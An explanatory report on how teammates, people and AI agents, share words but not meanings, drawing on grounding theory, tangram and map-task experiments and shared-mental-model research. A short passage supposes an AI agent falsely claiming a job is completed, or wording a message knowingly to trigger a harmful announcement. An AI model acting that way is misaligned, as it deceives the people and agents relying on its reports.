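# When teammates use the same words for different things: people, machines and multi-agent systems

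## What it means to share a word but not its meaning

People who work together coordinate largely through words, and so does much of the software that now works beside them. Sharing a word is usually enough, but sometimes two teammates use the same word with different models behind it, so in some situations they would apply it or act on it differently. This is a meaning divergence, and it is a hidden divergence until one of the parties notices it. It can arise between people, between people and machines, and between artificial agents.

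*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two language-model agents (large language models with a goal, tools and the ability to act over several steps) handle a large power outage in a city. One monitors the electrical network and the other drafts public safety announcements. After bringing a critical substation under control, the grid agent sends the message "Substation 7 is now stable." By "stable" it means that the substation no longer risks a cascading failure and is running within its technical limits, although it is still fragile and cannot take a full load. The public-communications agent, which was trained on public relations and crisis templates, takes "stable" to mean fixed. It announces that power is back downtown and that residents may return to normal use. Thousands of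 residents switch on appliances at once and overload the substation, causing a second, worse blackout.

Nobody in this story lies, and the message arrives intact. Reid and colleagues invented the case, so it cannot show how often such failures happen, but it is useful because its parts are easy to separate.

### Three levels of agreement

The two agents agree in words because they use the same term and would both accept the sentence about Substation 7. Two agents agree in use when they also apply the term to the same cases and act on it in the same way. The philosopher W. V. Quine's "stimulus meaning", the pattern of stimulation that prompts assent or dissent, is closely related. Two agents agree in representation when the internal states behind the term have a similar structure. Every agent has some internal state that links a word to expectations and actions, whether it is a person's picture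 of the situation, a program's variables and modes, or the activations of a neural network. Calling these states representations does not imply that the agent is conscious.

An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Suppose the substation can be in any of 100 states and both agents could inspect and label it for themselves.

| Condition of the substation | States (invented) | Grid agent's label | Communications agent's label |
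|---|---|---|---|
| At risk of cascading failure | 40 | not stable | not stable |
| Within limits but too fragile for full load | 10 | stable | not stable |
| Within limits and able to carry full load | 50 | stable | stable |

If agents share a word but agree on when it applies in only 90 of 100 possible states, they can exchange a million messages without a disagreement, provided routine work never reaches the other 10. If each message instead concerned a state drawn at random from all 100, with equal probability, the chance of getting through 20 messages without a disagreement would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. A long record of agreement is therefore evidence only about the states it covers, and the others may well be the ones that matter. For example, a substation recovering from a major outage has to pass through fragile states that routine work doesn't reach, so agents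 that differ on those states would first disagree during the emergency.

Agents that use a word in the same way may still represent its meaning differently. In the 50 fully working states, both agents say "stable", one because of margins in the power flow and the other because the incident looks resolved. Conversely, if both agents ranked all 100 states on the same scale of spare capacity but set different thresholds for "stable", their representations would be very similar, but they would still disagree on ten states.

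In people, the internal state that matters most here is the mental model, a working picture of how a system, task or teammate behaves that a person uses to explain and predict. Team members share a mental model to the degree that their models of the task and the team are similar, which psychologists estimate in several ways. Divergent models of a plan can produce incompatible actions or missed dependencies, as Reid and colleagues note of software agents. But similar models can still be wrong. Two operators who both believe that any substation within its limits can carry a full load will agree on all 100 states, and their shared mistake will black out the city.

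### Understanding that is good enough

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in conversation limit such differences. Their central idea is common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take to be known and accepted by all of them. Knowing the same thing is not enough, because each must also take the others to know it. Clark gives the example of a day at the beach with his son. Afterwards, either of them can describe a shade of pink paint by comparing it to a conch shell they saw there, because both remember the shell and each knows that the other does.

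Grounding is the joint work of adding to that stock. A speaker says something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a sensible next remark. If the evidence looks wrong, either of them can try to repair the misunderstanding, for instance by asking a clarifying question. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) summarises Clark and Brennan's view that people move on once they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, even if their understanding is incomplete.

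This is sensible, since conversation could not otherwise proceed, but it means that successful grounding leaves some differences in meaning. Someone who asks a colleague to fetch the big box only needs the colleague to pick the right one of two boxes in the room, even if the two of them would sort a warehouse of boxes differently. Abbaschian adds that grounding can resolve a difference but can also lead people to mistake it for shared understanding, because listeners often seem to accept what they have misunderstood and speakers readily take silence for agreement.

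The philosopher Robert Stalnaker modelled common ground as a context set, which contains all the ways the world could be that are compatible with what the parties jointly accept. This model can show the difference in understanding that remains after two parties accept the same sentence. Before the grid agent's message, all 100 states are possible. On accepting "Substation 7 is now stable", the grid agent rules out 40 states and keeps 60, while the communications agent rules out 50 and keeps 50. Both have accepted the same sentence, but ten states are in one set and not in the other. Abbaschian observes that this kind of mismatch need not visibly disrupt the exchange.

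Understanding a word well enough for one purpose doesn't guarantee understanding it well enough for another. If the communications agent's only job had been to turn a light on an internal status board from red to amber, its understanding of "stable" might have been good enough for years. It was no longer good enough when the agent used the same word to decide what to tell residents about their appliances, and nothing in the message marked the change.

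### Problems that look similar

A message is ambiguous when it permits more than one plausible reading. An instruction to "set the counter", an example from Reid and colleagues, leaves open which counter and what value, and a careful reader can see this from the words alone. Ambiguity leads to misunderstanding only if the listener settles on a reading the speaker did not intend. In the substation case, each agent had one reading that seemed complete, and neither had any sign that there was a choice to make.

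Missing information is easier to guard against than differences in meaning. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to fill in a structured form, the empty fields stop the booking until somebody asks for the missing details. A form helps much less when organisations interpret a field differently, because every field is filled in. The report warns that even in a shared format, a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have a different operational meaning for each organisation. One company might enter the date goods leave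 its warehouse, while the other reads it as the date they arrive. Reid and colleagues call this "semantic divergence" and describe the resulting failure as silent, since each agent acts consistently on its own interpretation.

Deception depends on shared meaning. An agent that falsely claims to have completed a job gains from the claim only if its listener takes "completed" in the usual sense. The same message from the grid agent would have been deceptive if the agent had known that its counterpart would read "stable" as fixed and had sent the message to bring about the announcement.

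The remaining case is open disagreement, in which the listener understands the message and rejects it. Suppose the communications agent had understood that the substation was fragile but judged that calming the public was worth the risk. The grid agent could have objected, and both would have been arguing about the same thing.

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, separate two things that are both ordinarily called "disagreement". They call evaluating the same object differently "divergence" and representing the object differently "misalignment". Their "divergence" is therefore close to open disagreement, while meaning divergence falls under their "misalignment". Divergence, in their sense, is the distance between judgements, so if one person gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the divergence is 0.6. Misalignment is a dissimilarity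 between representations, which researchers typically estimate by asking each party how similar various items are to one another and then comparing the two patterns of answers. Two agents who both give 0.95 to "Substation 7 is stable" have no divergence in this sense, whatever each of them means by it.

Their historical example is Galileo and Pope Urban VIII, who openly disagreed about whether the sun or the Earth stood at the centre of the universe. Yet the sun-centred and Earth-centred models of the time gave very similar predictions of where the planets would appear in the sky. Someone who compared the two sides only on predictions like these, or on the date of an eclipse, would have concluded that they agreed. More observations of the same kind would not have helped. Both sides could even explain why the stars look the same size all year round, one because the stars stay equally distant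 from a central Earth, the other because they are so far away that the Earth's movement makes no visible difference. Astronomers needed a different kind of observation, of the cycles of Venus, to tell the models apart.

Misalignment is not quite the same as meaning divergence. Two representations can differ without ever changing a judgement, whereas meanings diverge only if the parties would apply the word or act on it differently in at least one situation. Oktar and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, where people seem aligned but judge differently. Two people may both believe that vaccines come out of scientific research, yet reach opposite views on mandatory vaccination because one of them distrusts academic research. A researcher who didn't ask about trust would miss this difference. Researchers measure only the components of a representation they choose, so a match on those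 does not rule out a difference elsewhere.

The distinction also affects how to handle a dispute, because seeing the same evidence may bring people closer together if they only evaluate something differently, but may move them further apart if they represent it differently. For example, if one listener assumes that a source is usually right and another assumes that it is usually wrong, the same testimony moves their beliefs in opposite directions, even though both are reasoning consistently.

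### When a difference is large enough to matter

No two agents have identical models of anything. An engineer who has rebuilt a substation and a journalist who has read about one won't associate all the same things with the word. If every such difference counted, every conversation would be a misunderstanding and the term would be useless, so a definition needs a threshold for how much difference counts.

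Abbaschian, in a conceptual review that draws on nine fields from communication engineering to conversation analysis, provides one. Let M be the meaning the speaker wanted to convey, M′ the meaning the listener reconstructed, and d a measure of the distance between them. A misunderstanding occurs when

d(M, M′) ≥ τ

where τ is the point at which the difference becomes material. Consequences decide where that point lies. The difference is material if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. The departure from classical information theory is deliberate. Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication assumes that sender and receiver work with known and fixed rules for encoding and decoding, so that the only problem is getting the signal across. The word "stable" got across without a single error. The rules at either end were private,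 and they had come apart.

Abbaschian's definition applies to episodes of misunderstanding, while a difference in meaning persists between them. The two agents always differ over ten states, but they misunderstand each other only when a message concerns one of those ten. Judged by the action that follows, the rate of misunderstanding in routine work is zero. If all 60 states in which the grid agent says "stable" were equally likely, the rate would be one message in six.

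However, whether a message counts as a misunderstanding can depend on whether we judge by the listener's action or conclusion. Take a message about one of the 50 fully working states. The communications agent still concludes that the substation is fixed, although the grid agent meant only that it would not set off a cascade. The conclusion happens to be true and the announcement does no harm, so every such message is a misunderstanding only if we judge by conclusion. Abbaschian gives no concrete distance function and no value for τ, so the definition cannot settle the matter until somebody specifies what the exchange is for. This gap is probably unavoidable in a definition meant to cover everything from small talk to grid control.

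Abbaschian's definition of a misunderstanding does not depend on whether anyone notices it. If a misunderstanding had to be unnoticed, it would stop being one as soon as somebody spotted it. A misunderstanding can stay undetected, be detected but not successfully repaired, or be detected and repaired. The size of the difference in meaning does not reliably predict which of these will happen. Had the communications agent taken "stable" to mean a building for horses, its first draft would have revealed the mistake. Small differences with large consequences are more dangerous because the conversation around them looks normal. Researchers can most easily document the misunderstandings that somebody caught, so the hidden ones, which may do the most damage, are the least well recorded.

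### Who has the word wrong?

Measuring the gap between what two agents mean by a word does not show which of them, if either, is mistaken. DeVault, Oved and Stone took up this question in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006), using COREF, a dialogue agent that works with a person to pick out objects on a display. In one exchange, the display held four objects and the target was a solid red rectangle. COREF told the user that the target was a square. The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and COREF said no. The user asked which square it meant and finally objected that there was no square. COREF ignored the objection and went on to describe the square as solid.

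Inside the program, a symbol named "square" applied to any rectangle that satisfied

length ÷ width ≤ 1 + ε

where ε is a small tolerance of the kind that any classifier needs if its measurements are noisy. With an ε of 0.2 (an invented value, since the authors regard the exact figure as unimportant), a box 12 centimetres long and 10 wide would pass. The symbol covered every real square and some shapes that are not square. COREF and its users would therefore have agreed about squares on most displays, and about elongated rectangles too, and come into conflict only over the shapes in between.

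DeVault and colleagues reject the diagnosis that COREF's problem was a bad rule for squares. They start from the principle that nobody should deny that a machine means what it says on grounds that would also disqualify people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still ask of some tree "Is that an elm?" and be asking about elms. Such a person need not know any property that sets elms apart or ever have seen one, and may hold false beliefs about them, for example that they never grow above 30 metres. If people can mean what they say without accurate knowledge, reliable recognition or first-hand experience, then the lack of these cannot be what is wrong with COREF.

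The ignorant speaker can mean elm because they picked up the word from someone, who picked it up from someone else, in a chain that ends with people who know the tree at first hand and whose usage others choose to follow. The community's practice fixes what the word means, not the private picture in one speaker's head. Borrowing a word this way obliges speakers to treat it as standing for whatever others mean by it, and to revise their beliefs when credible speakers or their own observations contradict them. DeVault and colleagues call this duty societal grounding, which is distinct from both Clark and Brennan's grounding and symbol grounding, the linking of symbols to perception.

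The user's denial that there was any square on the display was direct evidence about the word "square", and COREF's fault was that it discarded this evidence. The authors sketch an improved version, which they had not yet built. It would respond to the denial by asking whether the solid object was a square, accept the answer no, adjust ε, and then identify the target as the solid object. Its initial rule would be as inaccurate as COREF's, but on the authors' account it would mean square by "square" all along and would be learning more about squares.

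On the community view, the object was not a square and COREF was wrong about it. If a word's meaning were instead the classifier inside each agent, COREF and the user would each have been right by their own standards, and every adjustment of ε would have given COREF a new word instead of correcting an error. DeVault and colleagues insist on distinguishing a speaker who is right but misunderstood from one who is understood but wrong. They strongly suspect that COREF's opening remark was a case of the second.

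Substation 7 is harder because there are two communities. Engineers have a settled use of "stable", press officers have a less firmly settled one, and each agent follows one of these communities. DeVault and colleagues allow that different speakers can mean different things by the same term, so the listener has to work out which meaning the speaker is using. On that view, the communications agent made the first mistake when it read the local expert's technical report in the press officers' sense. One could fairly complain that the grid agent should have chosen its words with its audience in mind, but that doesn't show it misunderstood them. DeVault and colleagues leave open how a system should tell, when its users use one term in different ways, whether the term has two meanings or one of the users is wrong.

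Their theory is also a better guide to whether a word is used correctly than to how its user will behave. A person who cannot tell elms from beeches shares the forester's public meaning of "elm", but the two connect different models with the word. In this report, that counts as a meaning divergence, even though a philosopher of Putnam's persuasion would say that both of them mean elm. If the forester sends this person out alone to fell the elm, they may cut down a beech instead.

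## Experiments on people in conversation

When two people can't point to an object, such as a tree to be felled, they have to talk until both are satisfied that they mean the same one. Psychologists study this process by giving two people a set of objects to talk about and recording which ones they pick. Their choices show whether they meant the same thing, which ordinary conversation rarely does.

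### Finding names for shapes

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated students in pairs, with an opaque screen between the two partners. Each student had a copy of the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram figure, a black silhouette made from seven geometric pieces. The silhouettes look vaguely like people or animals but have no established names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match, using only their conversation. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then checked the result, told the pair about any misplaced cards, put both sets in new orders and started again. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, which took about 25 minutes.

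In the transcripts, the two students built most of the early descriptions together. One presented a description, and the other accepted it, rejected it or asked for more. Earlier theories had treated a speaker much like an author writing for distant readers, who chooses a phrase that singles out the object and leaves the listener to work out which object it is. In one of the students' exchanges, the director called a figure "the rabbit" and the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh". The director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. If x is the first description and y the addition, the pair had now accepted x + y. A matcher could also replace x with a new description, z. One matcher asked whether the director meant the guy pointing to the left, and the director liked this so much that he used it himself in the next round.

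The cycle ends when both partners accept the same version, either by saying so or by letting the conversation move on. On later rounds, most cards needed only what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call a basic exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says okay.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
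| Placements made in a basic exchange | 18% | 84% |
| Placements where the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Placements where the matcher proposed a detail and asked for confirmation | 37% | 2% |

One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms sticking out in front, but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports similar shortening in a later experiment, in which one pair went from using 54 words and six turns on a figure to four words and two turns.

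Elimination can explain some of this saving. As the matcher places cards, each new description has fewer remaining cards to rule out, and the last card hardly needs describing. The cards run out the same way in every round, yet the directors' descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position during the first round and by only 0.4 during the sixth. Elimination therefore mattered while the pairs were still looking for descriptions, and much less once they could rely on ones they had already accepted. The listener's replies matter too. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer in which people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their repeated descriptions less.

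The pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards. This is good evidence that director and matcher meant the same card, but much weaker evidence that they saw it the same way. One pair never agreed on what one figure looked like and spoke of "your monk" and "my machine-gun". Knowing a partner's name for a card is enough to place it, even if the name seems absurd.

Agreement on a name may not extend to new cases. "The ice skater" only had to separate one card from 11 others, and two partners who had agreed on it for six rounds might still have disagreed over a thirteenth silhouette that could also pass for a skater. The students also had advantages that people at work seldom have. They knew that their sets of cards were identical, and somebody who could see both sides of the screen checked their answers after every round.

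Without that check, they would have had to rely on each other's signs of understanding, which are less trustworthy. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who lets the conversation continue may have misunderstood without knowing it, or may be pretending to understand. Listeners have good reasons to pretend. Questioning a confident description implies that the speaker chose it badly, and if the description was in fact good enough, the question exposes the listener's ignorance. It also takes up both people's time. So listeners put up with some uncertainty and trust that they will understand later, or that it won't matter if they don't.

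Even an honest "okay" can be unclear. Directors sometimes couldn't tell whether it meant that the matcher had followed so far or had found the card and put it in place. In the first round, directors followed up on 35 per cent of placements after the matcher had already accepted, for instance by asking whether the matcher had really got that one. By the sixth round this had fallen to 5 per cent. Dropping these checks was reasonable because errors were rare and the experimenters reported every one. It would be riskier for a team with nobody to report its errors.

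### Names that belong to a pair

People have to choose among names even for everyday objects. *All together now. . . This time with meaning* (Noble, 2015) reproduces an exchange from Brennan and Clark (1996) in which one speaker refers to a "docksider" and the other asks whether that is a kind of dog. The first speaker explains that it is a leather shoe, a bit like a preppy pennyloafer, and from then on they call it the pennyloafer. The new name is arguably less accurate than the old one, but both speakers can use it.

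Brennan and Clark found only a 10 per cent likelihood that people in two different conversations would choose the same term for a common object. Within a conversation, speakers keep to the term they have used before, sometimes even when a simpler one would do. Their shared term marks a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way, which Brennan and Clark call a conceptual pact. The pact holds only between those two people, so a speaker has to negotiate again with a new partner.

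Habit could produce much the same behaviour as a pact, because somebody who has just heard a shoe called "the pennyloafer" may find the name easy to recall whoever is speaking. Changing the speaker helps test the two explanations, since who uses the name should matter only if it is part of a pact. Barr and Keysar (2002) had listeners establish names with one speaker and then hear them from another. The listeners found the objects about as quickly as before, which favours habit. *When conceptual pacts are broken*, by contrast, reports partner-specific effects on comprehension. These results are compatible if listeners will accept a familiar name from anyone but expect a partner who agreed to a name to keep using it. Researchers still disagree about how far such agreements depend on the partner.

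The harm from not taking part in the original discussion is clearer. Schober and Clark (1989) repeated the tangram task with a silent overhearer who also tried to arrange the cards. In one version the overhearers listened to a recording, and in another they sat in the same room. Either way, they made more mistakes than the matchers, although they heard the same words. They could not ask for another description when one didn't help, and the speakers had no reason to continue until the overhearers understood. A colleague who reads the minutes of a meeting, or a supervisor who checks a log of messages, would have the same problem even if the record included every word.

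### One phrase, two landmarks

The tangram partners had the same cards, but the partners in the HCRC MapTask, a collection of recorded conversations that Anderson and colleagues published in 1991, had different maps, so the same phrase could mean different things to each of them. The instruction giver had a map with a route on it and had to describe the route so that the follower could draw it. Neither could see the other's map. The maps shared a starting point and most of their landmarks, but some landmarks had different names on the two maps, some appeared on only one map, and some appeared twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's. The collection has 128 conversations about 16 pairs of maps.

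The original labels in the collection identify landmarks by name, so two parked vans in different places count as one landmark, while "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs" in the same place count as two. The labels therefore cannot show when two people who both said "the parked van" had different vans in mind.

In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) went through the conversations again and coded every reference to a landmark twice, once for what the speaker meant and once for what the listener took it to mean. A reference is "aligned" if the two match. It is "misunderstood" if the listener settles on a different landmark and both people believe they mean the same one. It is "pending" if the listener has not yet settled on a landmark, for example because the speaker has only asked whether one exists or the listener cannot find it.

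In one conversation, for example, the giver's map had two vast meadows, and the follower's had only the upper one. The giver mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asked whether this was a vast meadow, and the giver confirmed it. The exchange looked thoroughly grounded because the question was sensible and the answer was true, but they were looking at different meadows. The question had not helped because both meadows had the same name.

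The follower's next remark helped by placing the meadow just below the blacksmith's and carpenter's. That description fitted only the upper meadow, and the giver accepted it, so for a while they both meant the upper one. Later the giver mentioned "a vast meadow" again, this time meaning the lower one, and the follower could not find it. They had repaired one misunderstanding without discovering that there were two meadows. Having a receiver restate a message is a common safeguard, but repeating the name here would have left the mistake undetected. The follower exposed it by adding the location.

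Across 13,077 references, Li and colleagues classified 72.1 per cent as aligned, 26.0 per cent as pending and 1.8 per cent as misunderstood. The average hides large differences between kinds of landmark:

| Landmark on the two maps | References | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical on both | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Same place, different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
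| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

The landmarks that appeared twice on one map accounted for only 7 per cent of the references but nearly half of the misunderstandings. People misunderstood references to them more than 50 times as often as references to identical landmarks. Different names for the same place caused much less trouble. When the giver said "the old mill" and the follower's map had "mill wheel", they might correct each other at first, but they usually soon agreed that they meant the same place. People notice a difference in words and sort it out, but they have no such prompt when two places share a name.

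However, the low rate for different names depends partly on a decision by Li and colleagues. They first counted 7.1 per cent of all references as misunderstood. They then merged the ten pairs of variant names, reasoning that participants generally recognised both names as the same landmark, and this moved 685 references from "misunderstood" to "aligned". The decision is sensible, but it means they partly assumed that these references succeeded and did not observe it case by case.

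GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, produced the labels from the transcripts and the maps. One of the researchers checked 504 references by hand and found at least one error in 5.6 per cent of them. Most of these errors would not turn an aligned reference into a misunderstood one. However, at the overall rate, a sample of that size would contain only about nine misunderstandings, too few to show how reliably the model finds them. In one conversation, the giver mistook the finish for the start, and the pair misunderstood each other for nearly half the session. The researchers think the model missed this partly because it could see both maps, which the participants could not.

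A more basic limit is that any coder, even a human one, has to infer what the follower was thinking from what the follower says. If the follower says "mmhmm", draws the route past the wrong van and never mentions the van again, the transcript may contain no sign that anything went wrong. The 1.8 per cent therefore mostly covers misunderstandings that left some trace in the conversation, and the true figure is probably higher. The 1.8 per cent also comes from maps that the designers altered to cause trouble, so it cannot be used as a rate for ordinary conversation. The difference between the kinds of landmark is more useful, because it shows where misunderstandings are most common even when the average is low.

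Li and colleagues followed each landmark through each conversation and found 1,665 sequences of references to the same landmark name. In 331 of these, the pair never reached an aligned reference. Some pairs gave up on a troublesome landmark, which they could often do because there were others to steer by.

The meadow case is a simple form of meaning divergence. The giver and follower would presumably have agreed on what a meadow is, but they acted differently on the same phrase because they had different information about the place. Comparing their maps would have solved the problem immediately. When the difference lies in the concept itself, there may be nothing similar to compare.

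### When people ask and when they let it pass

Repair is common in ordinary conversation. Abbaschian cites a finding by Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) that people initiate it about once every 1.4 minutes, and that it takes similar forms in widely separated languages. At that rate, people will probably soon question any difference that shows itself, so hidden divergence seems less threatening, but the figure includes only trouble that somebody noticed. In the vast-meadow conversation, the follower's first question was a request for clarification, and the misunderstanding began with the answer.

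Speakers are also poor judges of whether they need to do more to be understood. Keysar and Henly (2002) asked speakers how well their listeners had understood them, and the speakers tended to overestimate it. A speaker knows what the sentence is supposed to mean, which can make that meaning seem more obvious than it is. If the listener also has reasons to hide a doubt, a misunderstanding can last through a whole conversation, even though either person could have cleared it up with one question.

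Social position affects who asks for clarification. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe a study of job interviews by Ragan (1983) in which interviewers often broke off to clear something up, while applicants never did. When an officer reprimands an army private, the private cannot interrupt to ask what the officer means, though the officer can interrupt the private. In both settings, the person who most needs to understand may be the least free to ask.

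The medium also affects how often people check that they understand each other. Cohen (1985) had one person explain to another how to assemble a water pump, either by telephone or by typing messages that appeared on both screens. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask their partner to identify a part before going on. Typing was slower and didn't allow the same quick interruptions or changes of tone, so checking took more effort. Much of the communication between people and software is also in text, which has the same limits.

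Abbaschian reports that Corti and Gillespie (2016) found people less likely to initiate repair when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. People put the most effort into common ground when the conditions most resembled talking to another person face to face. This does not show that conversations with machines contain more misunderstandings. People might ask less because they expect less from the answer, or because they care less about being understood. But if misunderstandings are equally common with machines, fewer will be discovered, and fewer still if the machine seldom asks clarifying questions itself.

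### Differences that conversation leaves in place

In the experiments described so far, partners mostly needed to agree on which object they meant. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied what people associate with ordinary words and whether those associations differ from one person to another. They looked for differences that any theory of concepts would need to explain. As Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* explains, they avoided the long dispute over what a concept is. Some psychologists describe concepts as small theories, while others describe them as prototypes, so that a blackbird is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

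Averages are poorly suited to this. Suppose 50 out of 100 people are sure that seals are graceful and the other 50 are sure that they aren't. The average answer puts seals exactly halfway, a view that none of the 100 holds. Tucker and Messick saw that an average person calculated from everyone's answers might not resemble any actual participant. Marti and colleagues credit them with avoiding this problem in 1963 by using multidimensional scaling to look for consistent differences between individuals. Multidimensional scaling arranges items in a space so that those people judge to be similar lie close together.

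Medical Xpress (2023) reports that participants were split over whether seals are graceful. They mostly agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but differed over whether he is interesting. Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, concluded that most people we meet will not have exactly the same concept as we do of even something as clear-cut as an animal, and that their concept may be radically different. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) had already reported that people are unaware that others do not always share their concepts.

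Some of these differences may not lie in the concept that the question names. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have the same idea of a seal but different ideas of grace. Or they may share both ideas, but one has seen seals on a beach and the other has seen them underwater. Oktar and colleagues distinguish between representing something differently and evaluating it differently, and a yes-or-no answer about a feature cannot separate the two. Whether Trump is interesting looks more like a matter of evaluation than whether a penguin is heavy.

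Many of these differences would also go unnoticed in daily work. Two zookeepers can feed the same animals without noticing that they disagree about whether seals are graceful, until one asks the other to choose a graceful animal for a poster.

Abstract words are more prone to this problem than names for objects. A director who doubts that a matcher understands "the ice skater" can describe its arms and legs, and the matcher can check that description against the card. Two colleagues who agree that a plan is "safe" or a job "finished" may have nothing to look at that would reveal a disagreement. They can compare cases, for instance by asking whether a job is finished before anyone has tested the result, but they have to think of the right case first. In the tangram and map tasks, the experimenters supplied all the cases in advance.

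The stakes in these experiments were also low. A misplaced card or a badly drawn route harmed nobody, and participants risked little by asking a foolish question. High stakes could make people check more carefully, or they could bring time pressure and differences of rank that discourage questions. The tangram results don't show which effect would be stronger. They also cover only 25 minutes of conversation between two students, who by the end had already reduced most of their exchanges to a name and an "okay". A team that has worked together for years may have used its short names for so long that nobody remembers what they originally agreed, and its members' jobs may have changed in the meantime. Finding out whether they still mean the same thing by those names requires studying teams with different methods.

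## Studies of shared mental models in teams

Researchers who study working teams usually have no direct way to check whether teammates mean the same thing by a word. Instead, they question each member separately, infer that person's mental model from the answers, and compare the models. This can reveal a difference before it shows up in conversation. However, teammates may also interpret the wording of the questions differently.

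### Turning a mental model into data

This research began in the early 1990s, when Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas were looking for better ways to train teams. They proposed that teammates with similar models of their task and of each other can predict each other's needs, and so help without being asked. In their proposal, each person has up to four models: of the task, of the equipment, of what their teammates are like, and of how the team divides its work and communicates. Later studies often merge these into a task model and a team model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the work that followed the original proposal.

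Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Donald Norman, who studied how people use machines, distinguished a user's mental model of a system from a researcher's model of that mental model. Team studies can compare only the researchers' models, so an apparent difference between two teammates may come from the research method.

*The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to draw out a person's mental model. In paired ratings, people judge how strongly each pair of task concepts is related, for example from −4 (a high degree of one requires a low degree of the other) to 4 (a high degree of one requires a high degree of the other). Researchers can turn these ratings into a network that links strongly related concepts. In card sorting, people group cards describing critical incidents into piles that make sense to them.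 In concept mapping, they arrange a given set of concepts into a diagram. In cognitive mapping, researchers instead take the concepts from what team members say or write. Researchers can also give teammates a questionnaire about the task and count how many questions two of them answer the same way.

An example with invented numbers shows how ratings of word pairs become a score. Ana and Ben are firefighters who talk by radio. Ana looks for trapped people, while Ben deals with the smoke and decides when other crews may enter without breathing masks. Both regularly use the words "clear", "search", "victim", "smoke" and "entry". A researcher asks each of them to rate the ten possible pairs of these words from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (very closely related), then links the words in each pair rated 5 or more.

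| Pair of concepts | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Who has the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear – search | 7 | 2 | Ana |
| clear – victim | 7 | 2 | Ana |
| clear – smoke | 2 | 7 | Ben |
| clear – entry | 2 | 6 | Ben |
| search – victim | 6 | 6 | both |
| smoke – entry | 6 | 6 | both |
| search – smoke | 3 | 3 | neither |
| search – entry | 3 | 3 | neither |
| victim – smoke | 3 | 3 | neither |
| victim – entry | 2 | 2 | neither |

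Each network has four links. Two of these appear in both networks, and there are six different links altogether, so

similarity = shared links ÷ all links in either network = 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33

Identical networks would score 1, and networks with no link in common would score 0. Ana and Ben both use all five terms but score low, and every link they don't share involves "clear". Ana calls a floor clear when somebody has searched it and no victims remain, while Ben calls it clear when the smoke has gone and people can enter. If Ana radios that the second floor is clear, Ben may send a crew up without masks. Comparing their ratings before a fire could reveal this difference.

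The score depends heavily on the formula. If the researcher also counts the four pairs that neither of them linked, Ana and Ben agree on six pairs out of ten, or 0.6. If the researcher correlates the two columns of ratings, the result is −0.18. All three figures come from the same 20 answers, so a similarity score means little unless we know how the researcher calculated it. Many researchers use programs such as Pathfinder, which apply more elaborate rules than a fixed cut-off to select which links to keep.

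A network can also fail to show a difference in meaning. Suppose Ana and Ben both linked "clear" to "search", but Ana considered a floor searched after one quick pass and Ben expected a second, slower one. Their networks could be identical, because the points are only words. A researcher who thought to ask whether a floor is clear after one pass would find the difference. Andrews and colleagues also warn that a question can change the model it is meant to measure. For example, asking how fast a car can accelerate suggests that acceleration is important.

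Questions about particular cases come closer to measuring agreement in use. According to the review, most authors prefer to measure the expectations that a mental model produces, because these allow teammates to coordinate. But teammates' answers about a current situation can differ for reasons other than a difference in their mental models. A researcher might compare a pilot's and copilot's knowledge of procedures by asking each what air traffic control will tell them next. If their answers differ, one of them may simply have missed a radio call.

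### Similarity and performance

In a much-cited early test, Mathieu and colleagues (2000) had 56 two-person teams of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulator. Each student rated pairs of concepts about the task and, separately, about teamwork. The researchers used a network program to calculate how closely the teammates' ratings matched. Teams whose members had more similar models, whether of the task or of the team, worked together better and performed better. The quality of their teamwork accounted statistically for the link between similarity and performance, as we would expect if similar models help people coordinate.

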